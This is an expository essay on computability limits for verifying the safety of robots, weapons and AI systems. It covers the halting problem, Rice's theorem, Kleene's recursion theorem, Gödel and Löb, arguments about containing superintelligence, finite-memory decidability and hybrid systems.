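The halting problem also appears in an argument that doesn't involve judging anyone's program for harm. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that a machine's own moral deliberation may never end. He is concerned with machines that infer their moral principles from examples of human behaviour. His argument runs roughly as follows:

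1. A moral decision answers a yes-or-no question about an action, such as whether it is permissible. The answer must also be consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments.
2. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and within the time available. If it merely carries on with an earlier plan because it has failed to decide, it is not acting morally.
3. The artificial agent is equivalent to a Turing machine. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the agent will reach a decision or go on calculating forever.
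4. So nobody can guarantee that the agent will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

He illustrates this with a military drone committed to destroying military targets, especially aircraft, minimising collateral damage, and respecting international law. The drone has already decided to strike an enemy base when a group of civilians gathers there, apparently as human shields, so it must reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it continues on its course and strikes the base without having decided whether it still should.

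Step 3 is flawed. The halting problem shows that no checker gives the right answer for *every* program, not that no one can tell whether this particular drone will reach a decision. Even to show that no checker works for all drones, Passamonti would need a reduction, meaning a way to build any computation into a drone's moral deliberation so that the drone decides if and only if the computation stops. He doesn't provide one, and comparing a proposed strike with three commitments might be a short calculation that always ends. He concedes that some of the drone's decisions may be computable, but maintains that nobody can know whether it will decide until it does. This is false for many programs, since a programmer can prove in advance that they always stop.

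The last step is also doubtful. A program may stop in every case even if nobody can prove it. Likewise, a drone may be able to decide even if nobody can predict whether it will, and only an inability to decide would show that it falls short of step 2. Passamonti says that a human operator, unlike the drone, would always make a new decision. He gives no proof, and people sometimes hesitate until it is too late.

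Step 2 already requires a decision in time, which makes the halting problem largely irrelevant. An engineer can add a timer that calls off the strike if the calculation has not finished after, say, two seconds, so an endless calculation does not put the civilians at risk. In Passamonti's story, they are at risk because the drone strikes by default. Choosing a better default can be difficult, as in Fox's bus example, where going on is the worst option. But that difficulty would arise even if every calculation were certain to end eventually, because some could still take too long.

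Passamonti says that his conclusion holds for every machine-learning model. A simple neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers is a counterexample. It always performs the same number of operations, then stops and outputs an answer, though that answer may be terrible.

### Harm has to be defined first

The inspector wanted to know whether a weapon would ever fire on a vehicle that carries a red cross. She could read the program's code to check whether it contains a command to fire, but practically every weapon's program does. She could also ask whether the program ever sends this command while its own image-recognition software is reporting a red cross. That is a question about the program, but it is undecidable for programs in general because one can build the trap from Proposition 10 into such a program.

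She cares whether the weapon will actually hit a vehicle that carries a red cross, whatever the software reports. The answer may depend on mud on the emblem, fog, or a driver who turns into the line of fire, none of which is in the program's text. Until she specifies which conditions count and how the sensors respond to them, an algorithm has no definite set of cases to decide, so the question is neither decidable nor undecidable.

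She may also have to decide what harm is. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property harms them, and how likely an injury must be before an action counts as harmful. Since almost any action could lead to harm, a robot without such a threshold could hardly do anything. Englert and colleagues deliberately avoid defining morality and rely on general agreement about which of the two choices in their stories is better. This works for a closed railway track, but someone has to write a definition of harm into a weapon's specification before a checker can begin. If that definition mentions only what the software reports, even a perfect checker will clear a weapon that fires on an ambulance it has failed to recognise.

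## All programs, one program, and the robot's own program

Suppose the inspector has one control program to judge and has settled on a specification, so the harm she is looking for is a definite marked instruction. The harm problem is decidable for a single program, even though Proposition 10 rules out an algorithm that judges every program correctly. Either an algorithm that just prints "harmful" or one that just prints "safe" is right. The same is true for any finite number of programs. For a fleet with a hundred different programs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of verdicts. One of these lists is correct, and an algorithm that reads its answers from that list is never wrong.

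This doesn't help the inspector, because she doesn't know which algorithm to use. She needs either a run that ends in harm or a proof that no run will. The difficulty for a single program is finding that proof, which is trivial for some programs but which no one has yet managed for others.

### A program that waits for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture (1742) is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved it, and there is no known exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a single-author preprint with no known peer review, Pérez-Acle (2026) uses the conjecture to write a program that nobody can currently judge to be safe or unsafe. The program checks each even number in turn and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, so it is safe if and only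 if the conjecture is true.

Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps in a simplified computing environment. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without performing the forbidden action. For comparison, he wrote the same kind of program to test the false claim that every square is below one million, and it performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

If the conjecture is true, the search never ends, so a railway could reject the program because it hangs. But the villainous engineer could use the search as *B* in Proposition 10's switch software, which always finishes. The result is one particular short, fast program, and no one knows whether it will ever send a trolley onto the closed track.

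The Fermat program was in the same position until 1994. An inspector could have cleared it in 1995 but not in 1990, although the program had not changed.

If a fixed system of axioms and rules has proofs that a computer can check, and it never proves a harmful program safe, then some safe programs have no proof of safety in that system. Otherwise, a computer could decide the harm problem by alternating between searching the system's proofs and testing the program for harm, as in Post's argument. The system must lack proofs for infinitely many safe programs, because if only finitely many were missing, the computer could use a list of them to fill the gap. The result about all programs therefore does have consequences for particular ones, but which safe programs lack proofs depends on the system, and additional axioms may make a proof possible.

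### The reply from Cambridge

Many people who summarised Alfonseca and colleagues' January 2021 journal article for the public took it to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied on 25 February with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but not this conclusion. The theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

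Engineers can also replace a program that is too hard to analyse with another that does the same job. CSER points out that programmers can write code in ways that make it easier to verify, and mentions the successful verification of an operating system. A commenter in the online discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of programming languages such as Coq, which accept only programs that are certain to stop.

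A guarantee that every program stops is not enough to solve the harm problem, however, because the engineer could write the switch software from Proposition 10 in a language with that guarantee. Restricting the harmful act itself is more useful. For example, a weapon's designers could put a simple test before every command to fire, so that the program sends the command only if its image-recognition software reports no red cross. An inspector could then confirm from the program's text, without understanding the rest of it, that the weapon never fires while the software reports a red cross.

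CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is a good reply if the programmers want their software to pass inspection, but it is weak against the Darmstadt stories, where an engineer with a criminal record and a group of terrorists might be making that effort.

CSER does not claim that AI systems will be predictable in practice. A program can be so complex that it has consequences its makers never intended, even if nothing in the theory of computation prevented them from discovering these. CSER regards this as a great potential source of risk.

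### A machine that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the distinction between all programs and one program. They assume that the program *R* of a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, and that *D*, the state of the world, includes every input that a universal machine could receive. If so, they argue, judging this one machine is as hard as judging all Turing machines. They concede that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they believe that such restrictions would make a machine useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change.

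Alfonseca and colleagues support their pessimism with the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and leaves as many marks as any machine with the same number of states can. In 2016 the record holder among machines with five working states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About forty other machines of this size seemed never to stop, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that if such tiny machines are so hard to judge, a superintelligence must be harder. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that covers every machine of this size and confirms that the record holder is a busy beaver. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. A program with a million lines can be easier to judge than the Goldbach program if its programmers wrote it to be verified.

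Their assumption contains the important point that a fixed program can still raise an undecidable question. HaltHarm is a single program, yet no algorithm can tell for every pair (*T*, *I*) whether it will harm someone. This matters if a general-purpose machine receives a new task every day and a controller must decide each time whether to let it proceed. But an inspector deciding whether to approve HaltHarm for use needs to know whether *any* input leads to harm. The answer is yes, because *T* could be a machine that stops at once, so she can reject HaltHarm after reading its two lines.

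The ability to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable either. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the fact that *T* can run in isolation without hurting anyone. So a programmer could write an *R* that simulates any Turing machine in isolation, displays the result on a screen and never calls HarmHumans(). This *R* satisfies their assumption, since it can simulate a universal machine and its language contains a harmful operation. It is also provably harmless if text on a screen does not count as harm. Harm becomes undecidable only when the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger the harmful act. But any useful robot must connect computing to acting in some way, so complete isolation is not a general solution.

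CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. It argues against Alfonseca and colleagues using a remark by Turing that they quote. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the programs they carry out, and nobody calls people unpredictable in principle.

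General-purpose AI has since moved closer to the assumption that CSER rejected. Pérez-Acle's preprint is about AI assistants that write programs and submit them for execution. A gatekeeper has to judge each program from its code, without knowing in advance what will arrive. A weapon does not need to accept arbitrary programs. Its makers can install one control program and leave out any means of loading another in the field, although this makes repairs and updates harder. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for the weapon's own software. It is much more plausible for a drone that inspects enemy autopilots, since the enemy chooses the software it will have to inspect.

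### How a program can refer to its own text

Discussing a robot's own software, Englert and colleagues write that Proposition 10 supports the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AI systems may be hard to predict or verify. But the proposition does not show that a given robot cannot establish that its own program is safe. The opening post of the online discussion about Rice's theorem makes this mistake explicitly when it claims that an agent can't even determine from its own source code how it makes decisions. When KentuckyFC summarised the Darmstadt paper for the technology site Slashdot in 2014, in *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*, a commenter correctly replied that one needs a correct answer for only one program, the one in the robot's firmware.

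Self-examination does add a complication, because the robot's behaviour can depend on what it finds. To see whether this leads to a contradiction, we first need to know how a program can refer to its own text. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

The logician Stephen Kleene solved this problem in 1938. Yiannis Moschovakis remarks in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* (2010) that Kleene stated and proved the result in two lines of a short note, without drawing any attention to it. According to Kleene's recursion theorem, for any task that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves the theorem with a program that writes other programs:

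1. Choose a task *A* that takes a program text *r* and an ordinary input *w*. For example, *A* might print *r*, or check whether *r* is safe.
2. Write a program *F* that receives the text of any program *M* and writes a new program with two instructions: "Run *M* on the text of *M* and call the result *r*. Then perform *A* on *r* and *w*." *F* writes these instructions down but does not carry them out.
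3. Run *F* on its own text, and call the program that it writes *R*. Because *F* has taken the place of *M*, the instructions in *R* are: "Run *F* on the text of *F* and call the result *r*. Then perform *A* on *r* and *w*."
4. Now run *R*. It begins by running *F* on the text of *F*. Step 3 did exactly this, and the result was the text of *R*. So *r* is the text of *R*, and *R* goes on to perform *A* on its own text.

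*R* contains the text of *F* but no copy of its own text, which it computes when needed. If *A* is the task of printing *r*, *R* prints itself. Fenner mentions an 80-character C program of this kind. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* describes such machines as behaving "as if they were able to see their own descriptions". Real robots can more easily read their programs from memory, but Kleene's theorem shows that blocking this access would not prevent a program from referring to itself.

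### A contrary robot and an obedient one

Two hypothetical robots have the same built-in checker. The checker examines the text of a program and either returns the verdict "safe" or "harmful", abstains, or runs for ever without a result. When switched on, each robot first runs the checker on its own complete program, which includes the checker. The contrary robot executes the marked instruction if the verdict on its program is "safe", and otherwise stands down. The obedient robot carries out its mission if the verdict on its program is "safe", and otherwise stands down. In this example, neither running the checker nor carrying out the obedient robot's mission ever leads to the marked instruction.

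| What the checker does | Contrary robot | Obedient robot |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "safe" | Executes the marked instruction, so the verdict is false | Carries out its harmless mission, so the verdict is true |
| Returns "harmful" | Stands down, so the verdict is false | Stands down, so the verdict is false |
| Abstains | Stands down; it is safe but has no clearance | Stands down; it is safe but has no clearance |
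| Never finishes | Waits for ever; it is safe but has no clearance | Waits for ever; it is safe but has no clearance |

Both possible verdicts on the contrary robot are false, so no checker can correctly label every program "safe" or "harmful". This is the halting-problem proof in another form. The contradiction arises only if the checker must always reach a verdict. If it abstains instead, the contrary robot stands down, and the checker has not made a mistake.

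The obedient robot creates no contradiction, because "safe" is a correct verdict on it. The verdict "harmful" would be false, since the robot would then do nothing, but the checker need not return it. A robot can therefore run a checker on itself and act on the result without contradiction.

The two robots' programs differ only in what they do after a clearance. If the obedient robot's mission led to the marked instruction, the robot would behave like the contrary robot, whether or not anyone had planned this. A sound checker could then never clear it, so it would never start its mission. An obedient robot with a sound checker therefore never executes the marked instruction, whatever its mission is, though it might never do anything but stand down.

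To clear the robot that contains it, a checker has to examine the text of the robot's program. Running the program would start the checker again, which would run the program again, and so on without end. A very simple checker clears a program if the marked instruction appears nowhere in it and the program has no way of rewriting itself or loading new code. If neither the mission nor the checker contains the marked instruction, this checker will correctly clear the robot. (The checker needs a description of the instruction to look for it, but that description is not itself a command.) A slightly more advanced checker could confirm that a weapon's program has the red-cross test before every command to fire. In cases like these, a robot with enough memory for the check can determine that its own software will never perform the specified act.

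### Safe programs without a clearance

A checker that may abstain can be sound, but not also complete. Pérez-Acle shows how long a program has to be to escape a given sound checker. His checkers clear a program using a certificate, which is finite evidence, such as a proof, that a computer can verify. Kleene's theorem makes it possible to write a program *q* that obtains its own text and tries all possible certificates in turn. If *q* finds one that clears *q*, it performs the forbidden action.

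If such a certificate exists, *q* will eventually find it and perform the forbidden action, so the checker has cleared a harmful program and is not sound. A sound checker therefore has no such certificate, and *q* searches forever without performing the forbidden action. This means *q* is safe, but the checker never clears it.

The program *q* consists of the part of the checker that verifies certificates, plus some fixed code for the search. If this part has *n* bits, *q* has *n* bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple checkers, one of which clears any program whose text does not contain the forbidden action. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the additional code was 938 to 949 characters long. No checker cleared its *q*, and none of the four *q* programs performed the forbidden action within 100,000 steps. For checkers this short, *q* is mostly additional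 code. The checker and *q* are about the same size only when the checker is much longer.

Readers can check this result without trusting the preprint, since the proof uses little more than the recursion theorem and the two paragraphs above. Pérez-Acle calls the ingredients classical. As in the proof about halting, adding *q* to a list of safe programs would only produce a new checker with a new *q*. But an army loses nothing if its checker does not clear *q*, because *q* does nothing useful. The proof does not show that a sound checker must also fail to clear a program that someone needs.

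### Proving one's own reliability

Anyone who believes that the checker is sound can conclude from this argument that *q* is safe. The checker can't clear *q* the same way because it would first have to establish its own soundness, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 limit what such a system can prove about itself.

Suppose the checker clears a program exactly when a formal system *S* proves the program safe. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can verify its proofs. *S* must include enough arithmetic to describe programs and what they do. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The checker is sound exactly when *S* is consistent. If the checker cleared a harmful program, a record of the harmful run would yield a proof in *S* that the program is harmful, so *S* would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent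 system proves every statement, so the checker would clear every program, including harmful ones.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The program *q* shows why:

1. If *S* is consistent, the checker is sound and *q* is safe. The argument for this is so elementary that one can carry it out within *S*.
2. Suppose that *S* also proves its own consistency. Combining the two proofs gives a proof in *S* that *q* is safe.
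3. But *q* is searching for exactly such a proof. It will find one and perform the forbidden action.
4. The checker has then cleared a harmful program, so *S* is inconsistent.

*S* can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. (Fenner derives Gödel's first theorem, that such a system leaves some true statements unproved, from a similar program. It searches for a proof that it will run for ever, and stops if it finds one.)

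In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general theorem. Suppose *S* proves that if a particular statement is provable in *S*, then it is true. Then *S* also proves the statement itself. A robot that reasons in *S* might want to prove in advance that if its checker ever clears a program *p*, then *p* is safe. *S* can prove this only if it also proves that *p* is safe, in which case the robot doesn't need that guarantee. The robot therefore can't prove in general that its checker is right about every program it will ever clear.

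Despite this limit, the robot can still rely on the checker's proof that *p* is safe without a theorem about the checker. A checker can be sound even if it has no proof that it is. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of *S* in a stronger system, although the same question then arises about that system. The simple check that every command to fire comes after a red-cross test does not depend on the consistency of *S*. The limit becomes important when a robot's safety depends on the quality of its reasoning, for instance if it may take any action that it has proved to be safe. Anyone who wants to prove such a robot safe must assume that *S* is consistent, which the robot cannot prove within *S*.

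In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related theorem, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain. People trust the system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of tests or for no good reason. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

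In the simplest version of the proof, a program much like the one in the halting proof runs the AI system on the program's own text. It loops forever if the system answers "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate system can't answer "always stops", because the program would then loop and the answer would be false, so the program does stop. People who trust the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system can never give the correct answer. This version requires a system that always finishes and does not use chance. The full proof removes both restrictions by having the program examine records of the system's possible runs.

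Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the question of whether a program enters specified harmful states, provided that the AI system always finishes and does not enter such states itself. For example, people who trust the contrary robot's checker know that the robot will stand down, but the checker can never clear it. Panigrahy and Sharan also show that a similar limit applies to systems that estimate the probability that a program will stop and are never wrong by more than 0.25. For every such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

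Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is strict, since a system that solves everything else still fails if it misses this one contrived program. The humans in the theorem also succeed only by assuming that the system is accurate. They may not be able to justify that assumption, and their proof is worthless if it is false. Adding the assumption to the system's axioms would let the system solve the old problem, but not a new one of the same kind. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. Their theorem does not rule out a system that reasons better than any human on every problem that anyone cares about.

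### The human guard

In the first version of the railway story, a human guard checks the engineer's code by hand. Englert and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the guard can always judge it correctly, and they leave open whether a Turing machine could carry out human thought. KentuckyFC points out in his summary that if the brain is a Turing machine, humans can't always decide the question either, and he says Englert and colleagues "deliberately steer well clear of" this point.

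Suppose an algorithm could reproduce everything the guard does when he examines a program, including his flashes of insight. If he always judged correctly, this algorithm would solve the harm problem, which Proposition 10 shows is impossible. So he too would sometimes hold an innocent engineer forever or release a guilty one. Adding randomness to his method would not help, because, as Pérez-Acle points out, any random method that is right about each program with a probability of at least two thirds can be turned into an algorithm that is always right.

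The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989, that human minds can do more than Turing machines. Their argument, which Panigrahy and Sharan summarise, is that humans can see the truth of statements that, by Gödel's theorem, a formal system cannot prove. The usual objection is that humans can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound. The same problem arises with the program *q*, because one can see that *q* is safe only if one already knows that the checker is sound. If the checker exactly models the guard's own judgement, then to see that *q* is safe he would have to know that he never clears a harmful program, which no sensible guard would claim.

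Turing had made a similar point about machines. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) cites his 1947 remark that the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine can display if it "makes no pretence at infallibility". The guard does not claim to be infallible either. If he can make mistakes, a comparison with a robot has to be about how often each is wrong, and the halting problem does not provide those error rates.

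Even if some part of human thought is not computable, it doesn't follow that the guard can judge every program. He would need the specific ability to tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop. With that ability, he could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, by looking at a program a few lines long.

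## Finite computers, physical surroundings and learned controllers

The halting problem is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but a weapon's computer has limited memory. Mike James, who writes about programming, raised this objection to the Darmstadt argument in 2014. A machine with limited memory has only finitely many possible states. If it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever. So there is always a way to find out whether it stops.

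### Stop or repeat

This argument can be made exact by counting configurations. A configuration consists of a Turing machine's control state, head position and tape contents. Each configuration determines the next, so a machine that repeats one loops forever. *Linear Bounded Automata and Undecidability for CFGs* (Har-Peled and Parthasarathy, 2009) gives the number of configurations as *q·n·kⁿ* for a machine with *q* control states, *k* symbols and *n* squares of tape. A machine still running after that many steps has repeated a configuration and will never halt. James is therefore right that halting is decidable for machines with a fixed amount of memory.

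His count of the configurations, the number of states times the number of symbols, is far too low, however, because every possible content of the whole tape counts separately. A machine with 10 control states, two symbols and 100 squares of tape has 10 × 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, or about 1.3 × 10³³, rather than 20. At a billion steps per second, it would need about 40 quadrillion years to go through them all.

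James's argument also needs an extra step before it applies to a weapon, because a weapon's controller keeps receiving new sensor readings as it runs. If there are only finitely many possible readings, an inspector can map all the configurations, drawing an arrow from each one to every configuration that could come next. She then follows the arrows from the initial configuration until she finds no new ones. If she has not reached the marked instruction by then, no sequence of readings can trigger it. The harm problem is therefore decidable for a controller with fixed memory, even though there are infinitely many possible input sequences.

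### Memory that grows with the input

This doesn't contradict Proposition 10, because the switch software *A* needs more memory as its input gets longer. *A* simulates *n* steps of a program *B*, where *n* is the length of the input. *B* may write on a new square at every step, so *A* may have to store *n* squares. The counter alone needs about log₂ *n* binary digits, which is 13 digits for an input of length 5,000. On a computer with fixed memory, *A* would have to stop the simulation at some point, and a trap beyond that point could never go off.

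A program guaranteed to run in linear time uses a limited amount of memory on any given input, but no single amount is enough for every input. The program finishes within *c·n* + *c* steps, so it can't use much more memory than that. But the limit rises with *n*, which can be any whole number.

The linear bounded automata discussed by Har-Peled and Parthasarathy illustrate the difference. These are Turing machines that may use only the part of the tape that holds their input. Whether such a machine stops on a given input can be decided by counting its possible configurations, but whether it accepts at least one input is undecidable. In one of their proofs, the input is a row of padding symbols with a marker at the end. The automaton uses the padding as scratch space to run an arbitrary Turing machine *T* on a fixed word, and rejects the input if it runs into the marker. It accepts some input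 exactly when *T* accepts the word, because a long enough row of padding then leaves room for the simulation to finish. The switch software works in much the same way, except that a longer input mainly gives it more time.

So the undecidability in Proposition 10 requires unlimited memory, and unlimited inputs alone are not enough. It also arises only for some programs *B*. Suppose the robot notices that the engineer's software simulates *B*, and the robot then runs *B* itself. If *B* stops, the robot keeps the engineer in custody. If *B* repeats a configuration, the robot can release her. The robot waits forever only if *B* runs forever and uses more and more memory.

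The search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is such a program, but its memory grows very slowly. The even numbers already checked, up to 4 × 10¹⁸, fit into 62 bits. If a weapon's computer stored the current number in 64 bits, the search would reach about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and then start again from the beginning. Extending the existing check less than fivefold would therefore show whether this version ever performs the forbidden action, without having to settle the conjecture. With 128 bits, the question would still be decidable, but the search would go up to about 3 × 10³⁸, and checking every number would be hopeless.

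### A kilobyte of memory

One kilobyte is 8,192 binary digits, or bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents. That number has 2,467 digits, while common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80. A modern weapon has far more than a kilobyte of memory. Even limited inputs allow a huge number of possibilities. A controller that receives one eight-bit reading per second for an hour can receive any of 2²⁸⁸⁰⁰ different sequences. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, warned in 1967 that because of such magnitudes, arguments based merely on a machine's finiteness may not mean very much.

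This is a good argument that an inspector couldn't carry out James's method in practice, but a weaker one that she has no other method. For example, a program that only adds 1 repeatedly to an 8,192-bit counter goes through all 2⁸¹⁹² possible values, yet she can tell it is harmless by reading its two lines of code. A large number of configurations makes exhaustive search impractical, but a checker might still be able to take a shortcut.

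### No shortcut for every program

Pérez-Acle considers whether a program performs a forbidden action within its first *T* steps, where *T* is fixed. This is decidable, like any question with a fixed time limit, but he proves that no shortcut works for every program. A checker that is always right must spend about *T* steps on some program.

The proof gives the contrary robot from the previous section a deadline:

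1. Take any checker that always finishes and always gives a verdict. Write a program *d* that obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, and runs the checker on this text with the time limit *T*.
2. If the verdict is "safe", *d* performs the forbidden action immediately. If the verdict is "harmful", *d* stops.
3. Suppose the verdict arrives early enough for *d* to act on it before step *T*. A verdict of "safe" is then false, because *d* performs the forbidden action within the limit. A verdict of "harmful" is also false, because *d* never performs it.
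4. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that *d* runs out of time. Its verdict will be "safe", and this will be true, because *d* performs the forbidden action only after the deadline.

The lower bound on the checker's running time is only "about" *T* steps because the checker runs more slowly inside *d* than by itself. Pérez-Acle assumes a computer on which one program can simulate another efficiently, so the slowdown is a constant factor. The checker must therefore take at least *T* divided by some constant.

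The program *d* can be short, since the only part of its text that grows with *T* is the number *T* itself. A limit of a billion steps takes 30 binary digits to write down, and doubling the limit adds one more digit. So the checker's work can grow exponentially with the length of the text it examines. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and it doesn't exclude a checker that is fast on nearly every program, or one that is always fast but sometimes abstains.

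An inspector who wants to know what a control program does during its first hour on a particular recording of sensor data can run the program on that recording for an hour. A checker that analyzes the code without running it may answer in a second for many programs, but if it is always right, it will take about an hour for some of them.

Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to computers with limited memory to argue that "finite does not mean feasible". A program whose entire state fits into *m* bits has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so if it hasn't performed the forbidden action after 2ᵐ steps, it never will. He therefore sets *T* to 2ᵐ and concludes that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some program with text of length proportional to *m*.

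This result may not apply to small computers. The program that forces the checker to work so long is short, but it has to run the checker, which may need much more than *m* digits of memory. Pérez-Acle does not show that the program fits on the small computer whose programs the checker was supposed to judge. Computer scientists still expect judging those programs to be hard. Deciding whether a program with *m* digits of memory ever reaches a marked instruction is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast general method for such problems or proved that none exists.

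His result about the checker's own memory doesn't have this gap. If a checker and a few extra instructions fit into *m* digits, so does a contrary program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The checker will be wrong about this program, even though the program belongs to the class the checker was built for. An always-correct checker for programs with *m* digits of memory therefore needs nearly *m* digits itself, or more. For a program that runs without outside input, about twice *m* is enough, because the checker can store the program's state alongside a counter that goes up to 2ᵐ.

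An inspector can easily meet this requirement by using a workshop computer with a thousand times the weapon's memory, but it is harder for a robot to meet with its own memory. If the robot sets aside half its memory for checking, it can't always be right about programs that may use all of its memory. Similarly, the Darmstadt drone can't carry a perfect checker for autopilots that have far more memory than it does. A robot may still be able to confirm that its own program is safe.

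### All finite machines, or one of them

In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita claims that undecidability remains even when hardware is finite. He bases this claim on a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, and he calls the resulting obstacle "Trakhtenbrot's Wall".

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". The sentence "someone is taller than everyone else" is true in every finite structure of this kind in which no two people are the same height.

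His proof is another reduction from the halting problem. A run of a Turing machine that stops can be written as a finite grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each square of tape. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence describing such a grid, in which the first row contains the input, each row follows from the one above by the machine's rules, and the machine stops in some row. Some finite grid makes this sentence true exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could decide whether the sentence's negation holds in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

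Gumbau Mezquita reads finite structures as hardware configurations. He concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property for all possible finite hardware, and uses this against Melo and colleagues' proposal to build AI only from finite machines that are certain to stop. But he also states that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed structure. A weapon has one computer with a certain amount of memory, or perhaps three models with different amounts. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply when the size is fixed, because the grid in its proof has to be as large as the run it describes, and a run can be arbitrarily long.

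He anticipates this reply and points out that a system that modifies itself may turn into a different configuration, so certifying the current one is not enough. This is a reasonable concern about a system that can keep acquiring new hardware. But if a weapon only rewrites its own software on the same computer, every version it can turn into is already among the finitely many configurations on the inspector's map, because the software is part of the contents of the computer's memory.

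For a single fixed structure, Gumbau Mezquita relies instead on how long checking takes, which is a stronger argument. His example is chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to solve the game by going through them all. But he overstates the result when he says that, if P and PSPACE are different, some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so this assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and there are many growth rates between polynomial and exponential.

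### Can the surroundings serve as memory?

A drone's computer is finite, but the drone's position, speed and fuel level vary continuously. The usual mathematical models represent these quantities as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A tape of zeros and ones fits into one number between 0 and 1 if each square of the tape becomes a binary digit. To read the first square, one checks whether the number is at least ½. To move along the tape, one doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. If physical quantities behaved like this, a weapon with a small computer could still have unlimited memory.

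Engineers describe such machines as hybrid systems, which combine digital control with continuous motion. A hybrid system has finitely many modes, such as "climb", "cruise" and "descend". In each mode, its continuous quantities change according to differential equations, and the system switches to another mode when those quantities meet certain conditions. The harm problem then becomes a reachability problem, which is to determine whether the system can get from its starting state to a harmful one, such as a collision.

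This question is undecidable even for simple hybrid systems. In *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya worked out much of the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. Reachability is decidable if every continuous quantity is a resettable clock that runs at the normal rate. It remains decidable if the quantities change at other rates within fixed bounds, provided the system resets a quantity whenever its rate changes. But it is undecidable if just one quantity can switch between two rates without a reset, even when all the others are ordinary clocks.

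In the proofs of such results, clock readings represent whole numbers. For example, a reading of 2⁻ⁿ seconds can represent the number *n*. Two numbers of unlimited size are enough to imitate any Turing machine. *Universal Computation and Other Capabilities of Hybrid and Continuous Dynamical Systems* proves that smooth differential equations in three dimensions can also simulate any Turing machine, without any switching.

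These systems depend on impossible precision. With the code above, the clock values for 50 and 51 differ by less than half a femtosecond, or half a millionth of a billionth of a second. A slight disturbance would turn one number into the other and ruin the computation. Several researchers therefore suspected that undecidability would disappear in a model with small disturbances. According to *Noisy Turing Machines*, Puri was the first to study such disturbances, in timed automata, which have only ordinary clocks. Martin Fränzle then extended the idea to hybrid systems and argued that noise leads to a kind of "practical decidability".

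### What small disturbances change

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, let a disturbance of size up to ε affect the system throughout its motion. They count a state as reachable under disturbance if the system can get there for every ε above zero. A drone that flies exactly along the border of a forbidden zone never enters it in the undisturbed model, but the zone is reachable under disturbance because even the slightest gust could push the drone in.

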